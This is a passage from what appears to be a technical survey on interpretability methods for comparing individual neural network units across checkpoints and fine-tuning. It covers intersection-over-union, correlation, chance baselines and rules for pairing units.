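Late in training, the carrier sets of two checkpoints 20,000 to 30,000 steps apart still differed by about 30 percentage points more than this noise would explain. The excess had been 40 points early in the main stretch of training, so turnover was slowing, but it did not stop for any of the 169 constructs. Wilam tested whether his method could detect a stop by inserting artificial stopping points into the data. It found 99% of the abrupt ones, but it could miss a gradual slowdown to a stop that began after about 500 billion tokens.

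Meanwhile, performance on the constructs hardly changed. For 16 of them, the grammar determines or narrows down the next token at certain positions. For example, a colon has to follow "for x in y". Wilam had 24 series of loss measurements at such positions. From 84 billion tokens to the end of the record, 96% of the training, the loss was flat in 20 series and rose in the other 4.

The network depended on the current carriers. Removing them raised the loss at these positions more than removing a random set of the same size, by a median of 0.06 nats at 4 billion tokens, 0.25 at 84 billion and 0.40 at the end. Wilam also removed the carriers found at 84 billion tokens from the final network, where only 14% of them were still carriers. The loss rose by 0.14 nats more than with random sets (95% interval −0.01 to 0.42), so their effect could not be distinguished from that of random units. The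 final network depended on specialized units for these constructs more than it had at 84 billion tokens, but they were mostly different units. A researcher who found the important units at 84 billion tokens and removed the same indices at the end could have wrongly concluded that the network no longer depended on specialized units for these constructs.

Of the units that left a construct's set, 57% returned at a later checkpoint, compared with 17% of similar units that were outside the set at the same moment. However, no earlier set came back as a whole. Wilam describes the current set as a changing sample from a lasting pool of units that can carry the construct. Of the explanations he considers, the best supported is that many sets of units can do the same job and training keeps moving among them.

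Part of the turnover comes from using a cutoff, since about a third of the units that left a set were just below it. But Wilam found the same slow change with five other cutoffs, and when comparing the full lists of differences without a cutoff.

Wilam cites a study of GPT-2 models trained from different random weights. Over 80% of the "universal" units, those with close counterparts in the other models, persisted between 100,000 and 300,000 training steps. Units selected for being distinctive, as these were, may well be more stable than the top 5% for a Python keyword.

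It is uncertain how far these results apply to fine-tuning. They come from one training run of one model, and 1,000 steps of that run cover 4.2 billion tokens, far more than many fine-tuning jobs use. Fine-tuning also commonly uses a lower learning rate. Turnover slowed for all 169 constructs in a side branch where the rate decreased, but the training data changed at the same time, so the cause is unclear. Comparisons before and after fine-tuning still need a control, because further training on the old data can also change which units rank highest for a task.

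### The own-index test

Researchers can measure whether units with the same index still correspond in a particular pair of networks. In *Neural Supervised Domain Adaptation by Augmenting Pre-trained Models with Random Units*, Meftah, Semmar and colleagues (2021) ran a network that labels words in text on the same words before and after fine-tuning. For every pair of units, they calculated the correlation *c*ⱼₜ between the response profile of unit *j* after fine-tuning and that of unit *t* before it. The diagonal entries of the resulting table, *c*ⱼⱼ, compare each unit with itself before fine-tuning.

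Meftah and colleagues were interested in the diagonal, but the rest of the table is what tests the index. For each new unit *j*, find the old unit with the highest correlation. The own-index share is the proportion of units for which this is unit *j* itself:

*s* = (number of units *j* with *c*ⱼⱼ > *c*ⱼₜ for every *t* ≠ *j*) / *n*

If the unit orders in the two versions were unrelated, each unit's best partner would have a 1 in *n* chance of being at the same index, where *n* is the number of units in the layer. The expected number of such matches is therefore one, however wide the layer is. In a layer of 256 units, the share expected by chance is about 0.4%. Shuffling the indices of one version many times and recalculating *s* each time shows how much *s* varies by chance.

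The choice of inputs can change the result. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compares whole layers of Gemma-2-9B before and after instruction tuning. Layers at the same depth had similar activations in both versions on ordinary web text, but the later layers did not on instructions. A test that used only web text would have missed this change, so the inputs should come from both the old task and the new one.

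Estimating measurement noise requires a second set of inputs of the same kind, because running one version twice on the same inputs would match every unit perfectly with itself. The researcher repeats the comparison of the old and new versions on the second set and checks whether each unit gets the same best partner. If a unit's best partner isn't its own counterpart in the other version, the margin is the amount by which that partner's correlation exceeds *c*ⱼⱼ, the unit's correlation with its counterpart. The unit shouldn't count as having moved if this margin is no larger than the amount by which it typically differs between the two sets.

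A further control separates the effect of the new task from the effect of training in general. The researcher trains another copy of the old version on its old data, for the same number of steps and at the same learning rate, and calculates its own-index share too. The number of steps can affect the comparison. In Wilam's first analysis, twelve constructs seemed to settle at the same late checkpoint only because the last checkpoints were compared with closer neighbors.

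Suppose a layer has 256 filters, and each fine-tuned filter is matched to the old filter it correlates with most, separately on two sets of images. On both sets, 190 filters match their own index. Another 26 each match the same other filter on both sets, and the remaining 40 get different matches on the two sets. At least 74% of filters then match their own index on each set, compared with 0.4% by chance, so comparing by index is a reasonable start for the 190. The 26 should be compared with the filters they match, and the 40 need more images before their matches can be determined. Even some of the 190 may have changed roles. If filter 50 has a correlation of only 0.3 with its earlier self and less with every other old filter, it still matches its own index but no longer detects what it used to.

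## Measuring the overlap of two units

To tell whether a retrained network still has its eye detector, a researcher needs to measure how similar two units' responses are. Intersection over union (IoU), the score used to pair filters in the forgetting study, is easy to calculate but harder to interpret, because the score that unrelated units reach by chance differs from layer to layer.

### From two activation maps to one score

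IoU compares the regions where two units are most active. The researcher runs both versions of the network on the same image and takes one unit's activation map from each. If the maps differ in size, interpolation enlarges the smaller one so that each cell covers the same part of the image in both. Units in the same layer of the two versions already have maps of the same size, such as these:

| Old unit | New unit |
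|---|---|
| 0.1  0.3  0.2  0.0 | 0  2  3  1 |
| 0.2  **2.1**  **1.8**  0.4 | 1  **12**  **15**  **11** |
| 0.0  **1.7**  **2.4**  0.3 | 0  4  **18**  **13** |
| 0.1  0.2  0.3  0.1 | 0  1  2  0 |

The new unit's activations are several times as large as the old unit's, so each unit needs its own threshold, here 1.5 for the old one and 10 for the new one. Cells above the threshold (in bold) become 1 and all others become 0, which turns each map into a binary mask. If *A* and *B* are the two sets of active cells, then

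IoU = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

The old unit has four active cells and the new one has five, and they share three. Together they cover 4 + 5 − 3 = 6 cells, so the IoU is 3/6 = 0.5.

The IoU over a set of images is usually the total number of shared cells divided by the total number of cells where at least one unit is active. Averaging the IoUs of the individual images can give a very different result. If two units share 30 of 40 active cells in one image and none of 2 in another, the IoU over both images is 30/42 = 0.71, but the average of the two IoUs is 0.38.

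The best-known rule for choosing thresholds comes from Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*. For each unit *k* they set the threshold *T*ₖ so that the unit's activation *a*ₖ exceeds it in 0.5% of all positions in all images:

P(*a*ₖ > *T*ₖ) = 0.005

Every unit is then active in the same share of cells, whatever the scale of its activations. But a seven-by-seven map has only 49 cells, so a unit has on average a quarter of an active cell per image, and at least three quarters of the images have none. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) found in *Net2Vec* that even the best filter for a concept scored exactly 0 on many images that contained the concept, often because no activation passed the threshold. The rule therefore works better for totals over a large collection of images than for comparisons on single images.

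Because the share is fixed, a unit's mask can't grow when the unit starts responding to more things. Suppose a unit that detected eyes now responds equally strongly to eyes and mouths. About half of its mask moves to mouths, so the old and new masks share half of their area, and the IoU is 0.5/1.5 = 0.33. The IoU would be the same if the unit had stopped responding to half of the eyes and responded to something unrelated instead.

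Bau and colleagues compared each unit's mask with a region that people had labeled in an image, such as all the pixels showing a dog, rather than with another unit's mask. A unit counted as a detector of its best-matching concept if the IoU exceeded 0.04. This method produced the labels that changed for almost half of AlexNet's units after fine-tuning. It requires labeled images and can find only the concepts labeled in them. Comparing two units avoids both limitations but doesn't reveal what the units detect. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2020) use both kinds of comparison in *Dissecting Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning by Deep Visualization*. They compare units with each other to find the new channel that overlaps most with a chosen old one.

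### Correlation, mutual information and top inputs

IoU treats an activation just above the threshold like the highest one, and an activation just below it like zero. Pearson correlation uses all the values. For two response profiles *a* and *b* with means *ā* and *b̄*, it is

*r* = Σᵢ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)(*b*ᵢ − *b̄*) / √(Σᵢ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)² · Σᵢ(*b*ᵢ − *b̄*)²).

Correlation subtracts each unit's mean activation and divides by its spread, which removes differences in level and scale, so no threshold is necessary. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) uses correlation to match units between networks as different as image classifiers and image generators. It enlarges the activation maps to a common size and calculates one correlation over all positions in all images.

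The two scores can disagree completely. In the following examples, each unit has ten activations, and the two highest count as active:

| Old unit | New unit | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 8 7 6 5 4 3 2 1 0 | 90 80 70 60 50 40 30 20 10 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 8 7 6 5 4 3 2 1 0 | 7 6 9 8 5 4 3 2 1 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 5 5 4 4 4 4 0 0 0 0 | 5 5 0 0 0 0 4 4 4 4 | 1 | −0.38 |
| 9 8 7 6 5 4 3 2 1 0 | 0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 | 0 | −1 |

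In the second row, a small change in the order of the strongest responses reduces the IoU to zero. In the third, the units' strongest responses coincide, but their other responses don't. IoU is the better score if later layers react only to strong activations, and correlation is better if they also use weak ones. As a compromise, *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) calculates IoU separately for several ranges of activation instead of only the top one.

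The last row is the sign reversal that a tanh layer permits, which correlation detects and IoU doesn't. Mutual information, which measures how much one unit's activation reveals about the other's, would detect the relationship too, but it would not show that the sign had changed. It is

*I* = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of activation levels. If the units are independent, *p*(*a*, *b*) equals *p*(*a*)*p*(*b*), every logarithm is zero, and so is the total. Mutual information can detect relationships that correlation misses, such as a new unit that responds to both the highest and the lowest activations of the old one. But the probabilities have to be estimated. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, sorted 60,000 sampled activations of each unit into bins that each held 5% of them, with an extra bin for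 values around zero. They compared independently trained copies of a network based on AlexNet. In the first layer, seven of the eight best-matched pairs were the same as with correlation, so they considered the simpler score adequate.

A cruder method is to list the images that activate each unit most and count how many appear on both lists. If each list holds the top 20 of 1,000 images, two unrelated units would share 0.4 images on average. The count leaves out all but the strongest responses. It also doesn't reflect where in an image a unit responds, so a detector of dogs' eyes and a detector of dogs' noses could have nearly the same list even though their masks never overlap.

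### What unrelated units score

Suppose two masks each cover a share *p* of the cells and are independent of each other. A given cell is then in both masks with probability *p*², and in at least one with probability 2*p* − *p*². For large masks, the IoU is therefore about

*p*² / (2*p* − *p*²) = *p* / (2 − *p*).

If two masks are unrelated, their expected intersection over union is 0.0025 when each covers 0.5% of the cells, as in Network Dissection, 0.05 when each covers a tenth, and 0.33 when each covers half. A score of 0.33 would therefore be strong evidence of a relationship in the first two cases and no evidence in the last.

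If the masks cover different shares *p* and *q* of the cells, the chance level is *pq*/(*p* + *q* − *pq*). The IoU can't exceed min(*p*, *q*)/max(*p*, *q*), which it reaches when the smaller mask lies entirely inside the larger one. For a mask that covers a tenth of the cells and one that covers half, the chance level is about 0.09 and the maximum is 0.2.

Correlation can correct for mask size. The correlation between two binary masks is called the phi coefficient, and it is zero on average when the masks are independent. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) compared phi with IoU and three other scores on features of the language model Gemma-2-2b. They used each score to group features that tend to be active in the same stretches of text, then tested how well the groups matched the features' directions inside the network. Phi gave the best match. This is some evidence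 for phi, although the test used groups of features within one model, not pairs of units in two versions.

A recent study shows why the chance level matters. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) compared 12,288 learned features of one small language model with 32,768 of another on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, counting a feature as active wherever its value was above zero. Each first-model feature's score was its highest IoU with any feature of the second model. All the scores were between 0.234 and 0.411, and the paper describes the 99.98% of features that scored above 0.35 as strongly aligned.

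Two unrelated features would score 0.35 if each were active on 52% of tokens. Learned features are usually active far less often, so the score expected by chance may be much lower. However, the paper acknowledges that it has no null distribution (the scores of unrelated pairs) to compare its scores with. Its categories divide up the observed range of scores, so they show which features scored higher than others but not whether any features match. Even the best pair overlapped on only 41% of the tokens where at least one was active.

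### The best of many

Researchers usually compare an old unit with every unit in the new layer and keep the highest score, which raises the score that chance alone can produce.

Take a layer with 2,048 units and maps of seven by seven cells, like the last block of ResNet-50, and suppose that each unit has 10 active cells in an image. If the active cells are placed at random, the probability that two maps share exactly *k* of them is

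P(*k*) = C(10, *k*) · C(39, 10 − *k*) / C(49, 10),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The average is 10 × 10/49, or about 2 shared cells, which gives an IoU of 2/18 = 0.11. Only about one pair in 450 shares 6 cells or more. But with 2,048 candidates, the probability that at least one of them does so is 99%. The most likely result for the best candidate is exactly 6 shared cells, an IoU of 6/14 = 0.43, and in a quarter of cases it shares 7 or more. An old unit with no counterpart at all would therefore still appear to have a fairly good match.

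The effect depends on both the number of units and the resolution. With 64 candidates, the best unrelated map most often shares 5 cells, for an IoU of 0.33. With 2,048 candidates and a finer grid of 14 by 14 cells, of which 40 are active, a typical unrelated pair still scores 0.11, but the most likely best score falls from 0.43 to 0.25. Adding up the counts over many images also lowers the best score expected by chance. Phi corrects for chance in a single pair but not for choosing the best of many candidates, so the pair with 6 shared cells on the smaller grid still has a phi of 0.50.

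Real maps probably overlap more by chance than these figures suggest. Active cells tend to form patches, so the number of independent cells is smaller than the number in the grid. Many units may also be active more often in the middle of the image, where photographers put their subjects.

Raw IoU therefore can't be compared between layers that differ in resolution, number of units or sparsity (how small a share of cells is active). If the best match scores 0.45 in a late layer and 0.35 in an earlier one with finer maps, the evidence of a match may still be stronger in the earlier layer. Resolution also affects the score that Bau and colleagues described as "comparable across networks", even though their fixed threshold equalizes sparsity and they compare every unit with the same list of concepts. Fong and Vedaldi found that a GoogLeNet layer with seven-by-seven maps scored worse against labeled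 concepts than a VGG-16 layer with 14-by-14 maps, while an earlier GoogLeNet layer with 14-by-14 maps scored better than the VGG-16 layer. Coarse maps score lower against concepts because they can't follow an object's outline, but in a search among units they raise the scores of chance matches.

### A shuffled baseline and a ceiling

The researcher can measure the chance level with the same procedure. They pair each of the old version's maps with the new version's maps for a different image, using the same shuffled order for all units. This preserves the masks' sizes, their patches and any tendency to fall near the middle of the image. The researcher then repeats the whole search, including the choice of the best candidate, for perhaps a hundred shuffles. A real match should score higher than nearly all of the shuffled ones.

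Shuffling removes every relationship between two units, so a pair can beat this baseline just because both units respond more to objects than to background. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) used a more demanding baseline to compare independently trained language models. For each unit, they found the highest correlation with any unit in another model. They then repeated the search after replacing the other model's units with random mixtures of the units in each layer, and subtracted the second result from the first. The unit's excess correlation is this difference averaged over four other models. It exceeded 0.5 for only 1,253 of the 98,304 units in a medium-sized GPT-2 model. Gurnee and colleagues note that the 0.5 cutoff is arbitrary. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) used the same cutoff to follow units above it through training.

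Choosing the partner on one set of images and scoring it on another is a simple way to remove the advantage of searching. Fong and Vedaldi did this when they looked for the best filter for each concept. A partner that scored highest only by luck on the first set has no advantage on the second, so in the example above its expected score falls from 0.43 to about 0.11.

The researcher also needs to know how high the score could be for a unit that hasn't changed. To find this ceiling, the researcher runs the old version on the original images and again on slightly altered copies, then calculates each unit's IoU between the two runs. The alterations should be too small to matter to a person, but they can still affect the network. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (2023), adding faint random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.05, to the images used for Network Dissection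 changed the concept labels of more than 17% of the units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network.

A score can then be placed between the two limits:

(observed IoU − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

Suppose the best match has an IoU of 0.50 in two layers, and both layers have a ceiling of 0.80. If the chance baseline is 0.43 in the coarser layer and 0.25 in the finer one, that IoU is 19% of the way from the baseline to the ceiling in the coarser layer and 45% of the way in the finer one.

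### Criticism of IoU

Most published criticism of IoU concerns its use between units and labeled concepts, but much of it also applies to pairs of units. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that the scores in Network Dissection are unimpressive. Even the best examples reach only about 0.3, and the cutoff of 0.04 is unexplained.

Low scores are partly a result of the method. If a unit's mask covers 0.5% of the area and the concept covers 5%, the IoU can't exceed 0.1 however well the unit detects the concept. In their later study, Bau and colleagues describe a unit with an IoU of only 0.09 for airplanes. A threshold on its highest activation still separated airplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two groups), although the network had been trained on scenes and had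 no airplane category. In the 2017 paper, changing the cutoff altered the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The IoU of two units with masks of equal size can reach 1, so a difference in mask size can't explain a low score between them.

Another objection is that small positive scores may be due to chance. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, point out that Network Dissection has no significance test. They instead propose the AUC, which is the probability that a unit is more active on a random image with the concept than on a random image without it. A standard statistical test then gives a *p*-value.

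Network Dissection includes one control for luck in the search for labels. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the 256 units of an AlexNet layer, which preserves all the information in the layer, and repeated the search. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so luck can't explain most of the original labels.

The AUC is also less sensitive than IoU to false labels. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tested 18 scores by corrupting correct concept labels, either deleting half of them at random or adding as many false ones. A useful score should fall in both cases. IoU fell for 94% of units when labels were deleted and for nearly all units when labels were added. The AUC fell for only 59% of units when labels were added, because false labels for a rare concept barely affect it. Recall, here the share of a unit's active inputs that contain the concept, never fell when labels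 were added. For pairs of units, this means IoU can detect when a response has narrowed or broadened, provided the threshold lets the size of the mask change.

Pearson correlation also passed both tests, and it was better than IoU at identifying the right concept for units whose role was known. Its average rank among the scores was 1.6, against 6.7 for IoU. According to the paper, this is probably because turning activations into ones and zeros discards information and no single threshold suits all units. This is a good reason to report correlation alongside IoU, or instead of it when the strongest responses are not of particular interest.

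*Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021) objects to using IoU both to choose an explanation and to judge it. Some methods label units with combinations such as "water or river", and the best IoU rises as the combinations get longer, whether or not the explanation is more useful. The paper judges explanations by a separate score, the share of a concept's regions that the unit detects. It is the same mistake to choose a unit's partner by IoU and then cite that IoU as evidence for the match. IoU is still used to choose labels, for example in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025).

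Freiesleben's most serious objection is that a unit's high IoU with a concept doesn't show what effect the unit has downstream. He considers the effects of removing single units too small to show that they have the concept's role in the network's decisions. Removing groups did far more damage in the ski-resort experiment, and Bau and colleagues found similar losses on average across all 365 kinds of scene. They also found that units important to many kinds of scene tended to have higher IoU with a concept, but this tendency doesn't establish the role of any particular unit.

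## Choosing a partner for each unit

Comparing every old unit with every new one produces a table of similarity scores, with 65,536 entries for a layer of 256 units. The researcher then needs a rule for pairing units based on these scores. Different rules can lead to contradictory conclusions about the same unit, so a claim that "unit 2 moved" or "unit 2 disappeared" means little unless the reader knows which rule produced it.

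### Five rules on one table

Suppose a layer has three units, and the overlaps (IoU) between its old and new versions are:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Old 2 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Old 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

A comparison by index uses only the diagonal values, 0.20, 0.65 and 0.05. Judged by these values alone, only unit 2 kept its role.

Best match pairs each old unit with the new unit that has the highest score in its row. Old 1 and old 2 both go to new 2, and old 3 goes to new 1. Under this rule, two old units can share a partner, and a new unit can end up with none, as new 3 does here. The result also depends on which set of units we start from. If we start from the new units and take the highest score in each column, new 3 gets old 2 as its partner, with an overlap of 0.30.

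One-to-one assignment uses every new unit exactly once and maximizes the total overlap. The best of the six possible assignments matches old 1 to new 2, old 2 to new 3 and old 3 to new 1, for a total of 0.70 + 0.30 + 0.60 = 1.60. The second best matches old 1 to new 3, old 2 to new 2 and old 3 to new 1, for a total of 0.10 + 0.65 + 0.60 = 1.35. The best assignment has 0.35 less overlap for old 2 but 0.60 more for old 1 than the second best.

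Choosing a partner for each unit is a linear assignment problem, like activation matching in Git Re-Basin. *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers* (2025) solves one with a routine from the Python library SciPy.

Because each unit can have only one partner, a unit's partner can change even when its own scores don't. If old 1 overlapped with new 2 by only 0.40, the best total would be 1.35, and old 2 would be paired with new 2 after all. The one-partner rule also causes a problem in continual learning, where a network has many versions, because pairing the first version with the second and the second with the third can give different partners from pairing the first directly with the third. According to *Model Merging* (2026), most methods of this kind handle only two models at a time, aligning one to a chosen reference.

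Mutual nearest neighbors keeps a pair only if each unit is the other's best match. Old 1 and new 2 qualify, as do old 3 and new 1. Old 2's best match is new 2, but new 2's best match is old 1, so old 2 has no partner. New 3 has no partner either. The rule sets no minimum score, so two units can be each other's best match with an overlap of 0.05. The overlap of each remaining pair therefore still has to exceed the chance level.

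Soft matching can divide a unit among several partners. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, explain it as a shipping problem. Each old unit is a warehouse with an equal share of the goods, each new unit is a warehouse that must receive an equal share, and the aim is to ship everything as cheaply as possible. If *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of old unit *i* and new unit *j*, and *P*ᵢⱼ is the weight sent from one to the other, the best plan maximizes

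Σᵢⱼ *P*ᵢⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ

where each old unit sends out a total of 1/*n*(old), each new unit receives 1/*n*(new), and no weight is negative. When the layers have the same number of units, splitting brings no advantage, and the result is the one-to-one assignment. Soft matching therefore also pairs old 2 with new 3 in this table.

The plan starts splitting units when the layers differ in size. Suppose an engineer deletes new 1. Each old unit now sends a third of the total weight, and new 2 and new 3 each receive half. The best plan sends all of old 1 to new 2, all of old 3 to new 3, and half of old 2 to each. It matches old 3 with new 3 even though they overlap by only 0.05, because all the weight has to be assigned.

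For old unit 2 in the original table, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Partner of old 2 | Overlap | Apparent outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same index | New 2 | 0.65 | Kept its role |
| Best match | New 2 | 0.65 | Kept its role, but shares its partner with old 1 |
| One-to-one | New 3 | 0.30 | Moved and changed a great deal |
| Mutual nearest neighbors | None | – | Has no counterpart |
| Soft matching | New 3 | 0.30 | Moved and changed a great deal |

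If the question is whether the new layer still has a unit that responds where old 2 did, best match correctly gives yes. Comparison by index agrees only because the two units happen to have the same number. The results of the other three rules also depend on old 1, which overlaps slightly more with the same new unit. The two old units must have been partly redundant. Because 1 − IoU satisfies the triangle inequality, the distance between old 1 and old 2 is at most 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65, so their IoU is at least 0.35. The researcher can confirm this by scoring the old units against each other.

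Matching each old unit to its most similar new unit is the natural starting point for a study of forgetting. Matching in the other direction finds new units with no predecessor. One-to-one assignment can show whether the network now has fewer separate detectors, but a low score is not evidence that a detector was lost until someone has checked the old unit's similarity to the other new units.

### Four networks trained from scratch

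In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li and colleagues applied both best match and one-to-one assignment to real networks. They trained four copies of an AlexNet-based network on ImageNet, each from different random weights. All four classified between 58.65% and 58.84% of validation images correctly. Li and colleagues ran the networks on the whole validation set, calculated the correlation between every unit of one network and every unit in the same layer of another, and used these correlations to pair the units.

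For most units in the first layer, particularly those with high correlations, the two rules chose the same partner. The best-matched units had correlations near 1, so the second network had learned almost exact counterparts. The correlations fell steadily from there to about 0.3 for the worst-matched units. Agreement also varied greatly between layers:

| Convolutional layer | Units | Units with no match above 0.5 |
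|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

In the fourth layer, only about 30 of the 384 units had a counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate on the same task even when most units in some layers have no close counterpart, so a unit may lose its match after retraining without the network losing any ability. These networks had different starting weights, however, so the figures don't predict the effect of fine-tuning.

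Where the two rules disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse than the best match. Li and colleagues offer a hypothesis to explain this. One network might use six filters to represent human faces, while the other covers the same range of responses with five. Five of the six would then get a reasonable partner, and the sixth would be paired with a leftover filter almost unrelated to it. A researcher who saw only the assignment would think the sixth filter's information was missing from the other network.

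Li and colleagues also dropped the requirement of a single partner and trained a mapping that predicts each unit in one network from a weighted sum of the units in the other, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. In the first layer, the mapping used an average of 4.7 units to predict each target unit, with an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 without the penalty. In the second layer, it used an average of 2.5 units, with an error of 0.392, compared with 0.372 without the penalty. In these two layers, small groups of units in one network could therefore approximate single units in the other. In the three deeper layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty. Li and colleagues could not fully explain this, so it remains unclear whether the networks had learned different things in those layers or the mapping had trained badly.

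Maximum matching similarity, described in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, suits the six-filter case. It is based on the largest group of units in each network such that every unit in one group is close to a weighted sum of the units in the other. The score is the share of all units that belong to these groups. If six filters and five filters cover the same responses, all eleven count as matched.

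### Leaving units unmatched

Later methods avoid forced pairs by leaving some units unpaired. *Rosetta Neurons* uses a looser form of mutual nearest neighbors, in which two units form a pair if each is among the other's five closest. It searches across all layers and compares an image generator with several image-recognition networks on 1,600 generated pictures. The search typically finds around 50 concepts that the networks share. To handle duplicates, it also matches the generator with itself and groups the units that pair up.

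Allowing more neighbors adds pairs, some of which may be weak. If we allowed two neighbors in the three-unit table, old 2 and new 2 would become a pair, but so would old 1 and new 1, whose overlap is only 0.20. A strict limit gives a short list of dependable pairs but doesn't show what happened to the other units.

*Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* (Kapoor, Williams and Khosla, 2026) changes soft matching so that it ships only a chosen fraction of the weight. With a fraction of two-thirds, the method pairs old 1 with new 2 and old 3 with new 1 in the three-unit table, and leaves out old 2 and new 3. Kapoor et al. choose the fraction by calculating the shipping cost for many values and finding the bend in the curve, where including more units starts to raise that cost sharply.

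Their simulations show how much forced pairs can distort a comparison. They compared a reference layer of 100 units with two candidates. Candidate A had counterparts of all 100 units, plus 60 units of pure noise. Candidate B had 100 units, of which only 80 matched the reference. Ordinary soft matching scored B higher, with an average correlation of 0.415 against 0.339 for A, because it had to find partners for A's noise units. The partial version correctly scored A higher, at 0.715 against 0.645 for B. In real image networks, the images that activate a unit most (its maximally exciting images) were similar for well-matched units and different for unmatched ones.

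Best match has the opposite weakness when a researcher averages its scores to rate a whole layer, because a wide layer can contain good matches for the units of very different layers. Khosla and Williams give an example with two three-unit layers that have nothing in common and a third layer that contains copies of all six units. Best match gives both small layers a perfect score of 1 against the large one, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the small layers resemble each other. Soft matching gives each small layer 0.5, because half of the large layer's units have no counterpart in it.

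### When the new layer mixes the old units

All these rules assume that the right partners exist. Suppose instead that two old units have uncorrelated activations *a* and *b* with the same spread, and that the two new units compute

*u* = (*a* + *b*)/√2 and *v* = (*b* − *a*)/√2.

If we plot each image as a point, with one unit's activation on each axis, the new points are the old ones rotated by 45 degrees. Each new unit has a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71 with each old one, so neither pairing is better. The new layer has still lost no information, since *a* = (*u* − *v*)/√2 and *b* = (*u* + *v*)/√2. If *a* detected eyes and *b* detected wheels, the new layer would have no eye detector, but the next layer could still recover the eye signal with a weighted sum.

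Scores fall further as units mix more features. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) show in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* that a unit that mixes *n* uncorrelated features equally has a correlation of 1/√*n* with a unit that represents just one of them. The correlation is 0.58 for three features and 0.1 for a hundred. Two layers that both mix features can also group them differently. If one layer's units combine features 1 and 2, and 3 and 4, while the other's combine 2 and 3, and 4 and 5, the best pairs have a correlation of only 0.5.

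Longon and colleagues observed this in small networks that had to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 units. They trained two copies of each size from different random weights. Even when only the features that both copies had learned were counted, almost no unit in one copy had a mix of features that correlated above 0.5 with that of any unit in the other. When they separated the features with sparse autoencoders before matching, the scores rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 units but fell for those with 8, perhaps because the 8-unit copies had fewer features in common.

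A ReLU limits how far a layer can rotate without changing what it computes. Suppose *a* and *b* are two units' totals before the ReLU, and that one image gives *a* = −1 and *b* = 0 while another gives *a* = 0 and *b* = −1. The old units output (0, 0) for both images. The rotated units output (0, 0.71) for the first and (0, 0) for the second. The next layer can tell the images apart only from the rotated units, so the two sets of units don't carry the same information.

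In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turn this observation into a theorem. Suppose a linear map converts one network's totals before the ReLU into the other's, and the same is true in the next layer. Then every unit that the first network uses has its own counterpart in the second, apart from a change of scale. A network uses a unit if the unit's total is above zero on some of the task's inputs and below zero on others, and the next layer gives its activation some weight. If the task needs at least *m* such units in a layer of width *d*, at least a fraction *m*/*d* of the layer's units must match. For a task that needs 64 units in a layer of 256, the theorem guarantees matches for only a quarter of them. An exact linear relation is also a strong assumption, although Yamins and Nayebi have versions of the theorem for approximate ones.

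Experiments suggest that individual units matter in convolutional networks. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, paired the units of independently trained networks one to one, then applied a random rotation to one network's activations and paired them again. In ResNet-18, the average correlation of the pairs ranged across layers from 0.20 to 0.72 before the rotation and from 0.15 to 0.58 after it. The other three convolutional networks gave similar results. If the units had been arbitrary mixtures, the rotation should have made no difference. Khosla and Williams had earlier rotated layers step by step and found that the match worsened gradually, even between networks with different designs or training data.

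In vision transformers, the random rotation left the scores unchanged. Kapoor and colleagues examined a summary vector that these networks update from layer to layer. We would expect this result if the network can rotate its residual stream freely. Pairing positions in such a vector one-to-one is therefore of little use for independently trained transformers. Fine-tuning starts from the old version's axes, and there is no obvious reason for it to rotate all of them, but smaller groups of units may still mix.

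The two groups disagree about why the axes line up. Yamins and Nayebi attribute the alignment to hard tasks, which leave few good solutions. Kapoor and colleagues attribute it to the shared images and network design. They found that nearly all the similarity between networks appeared during the first pass through the training data, long before accuracy peaked. But they tracked similarity over training with a measure that ignores rotations, so their curves don't show when the individual units came to match.

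Independent component analysis can sometimes undo a rotation before pairing. It looks for directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) applies it to each network separately, then pairs the resulting directions by one-to-one assignment. In the example above, this would recover *a* and *b* from *u* and *v* if the eye and wheel signals were independent and not normally distributed.

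### Measures that ignore individual units

Another option is to compare the layers without pairing units. Let *X* and *Y* be the tables of old and new activations, with one row per input and one column per unit, after subtracting each column's mean. Procrustes analysis looks for the rotation or reflection *Q* that brings the new table closest to the old one:

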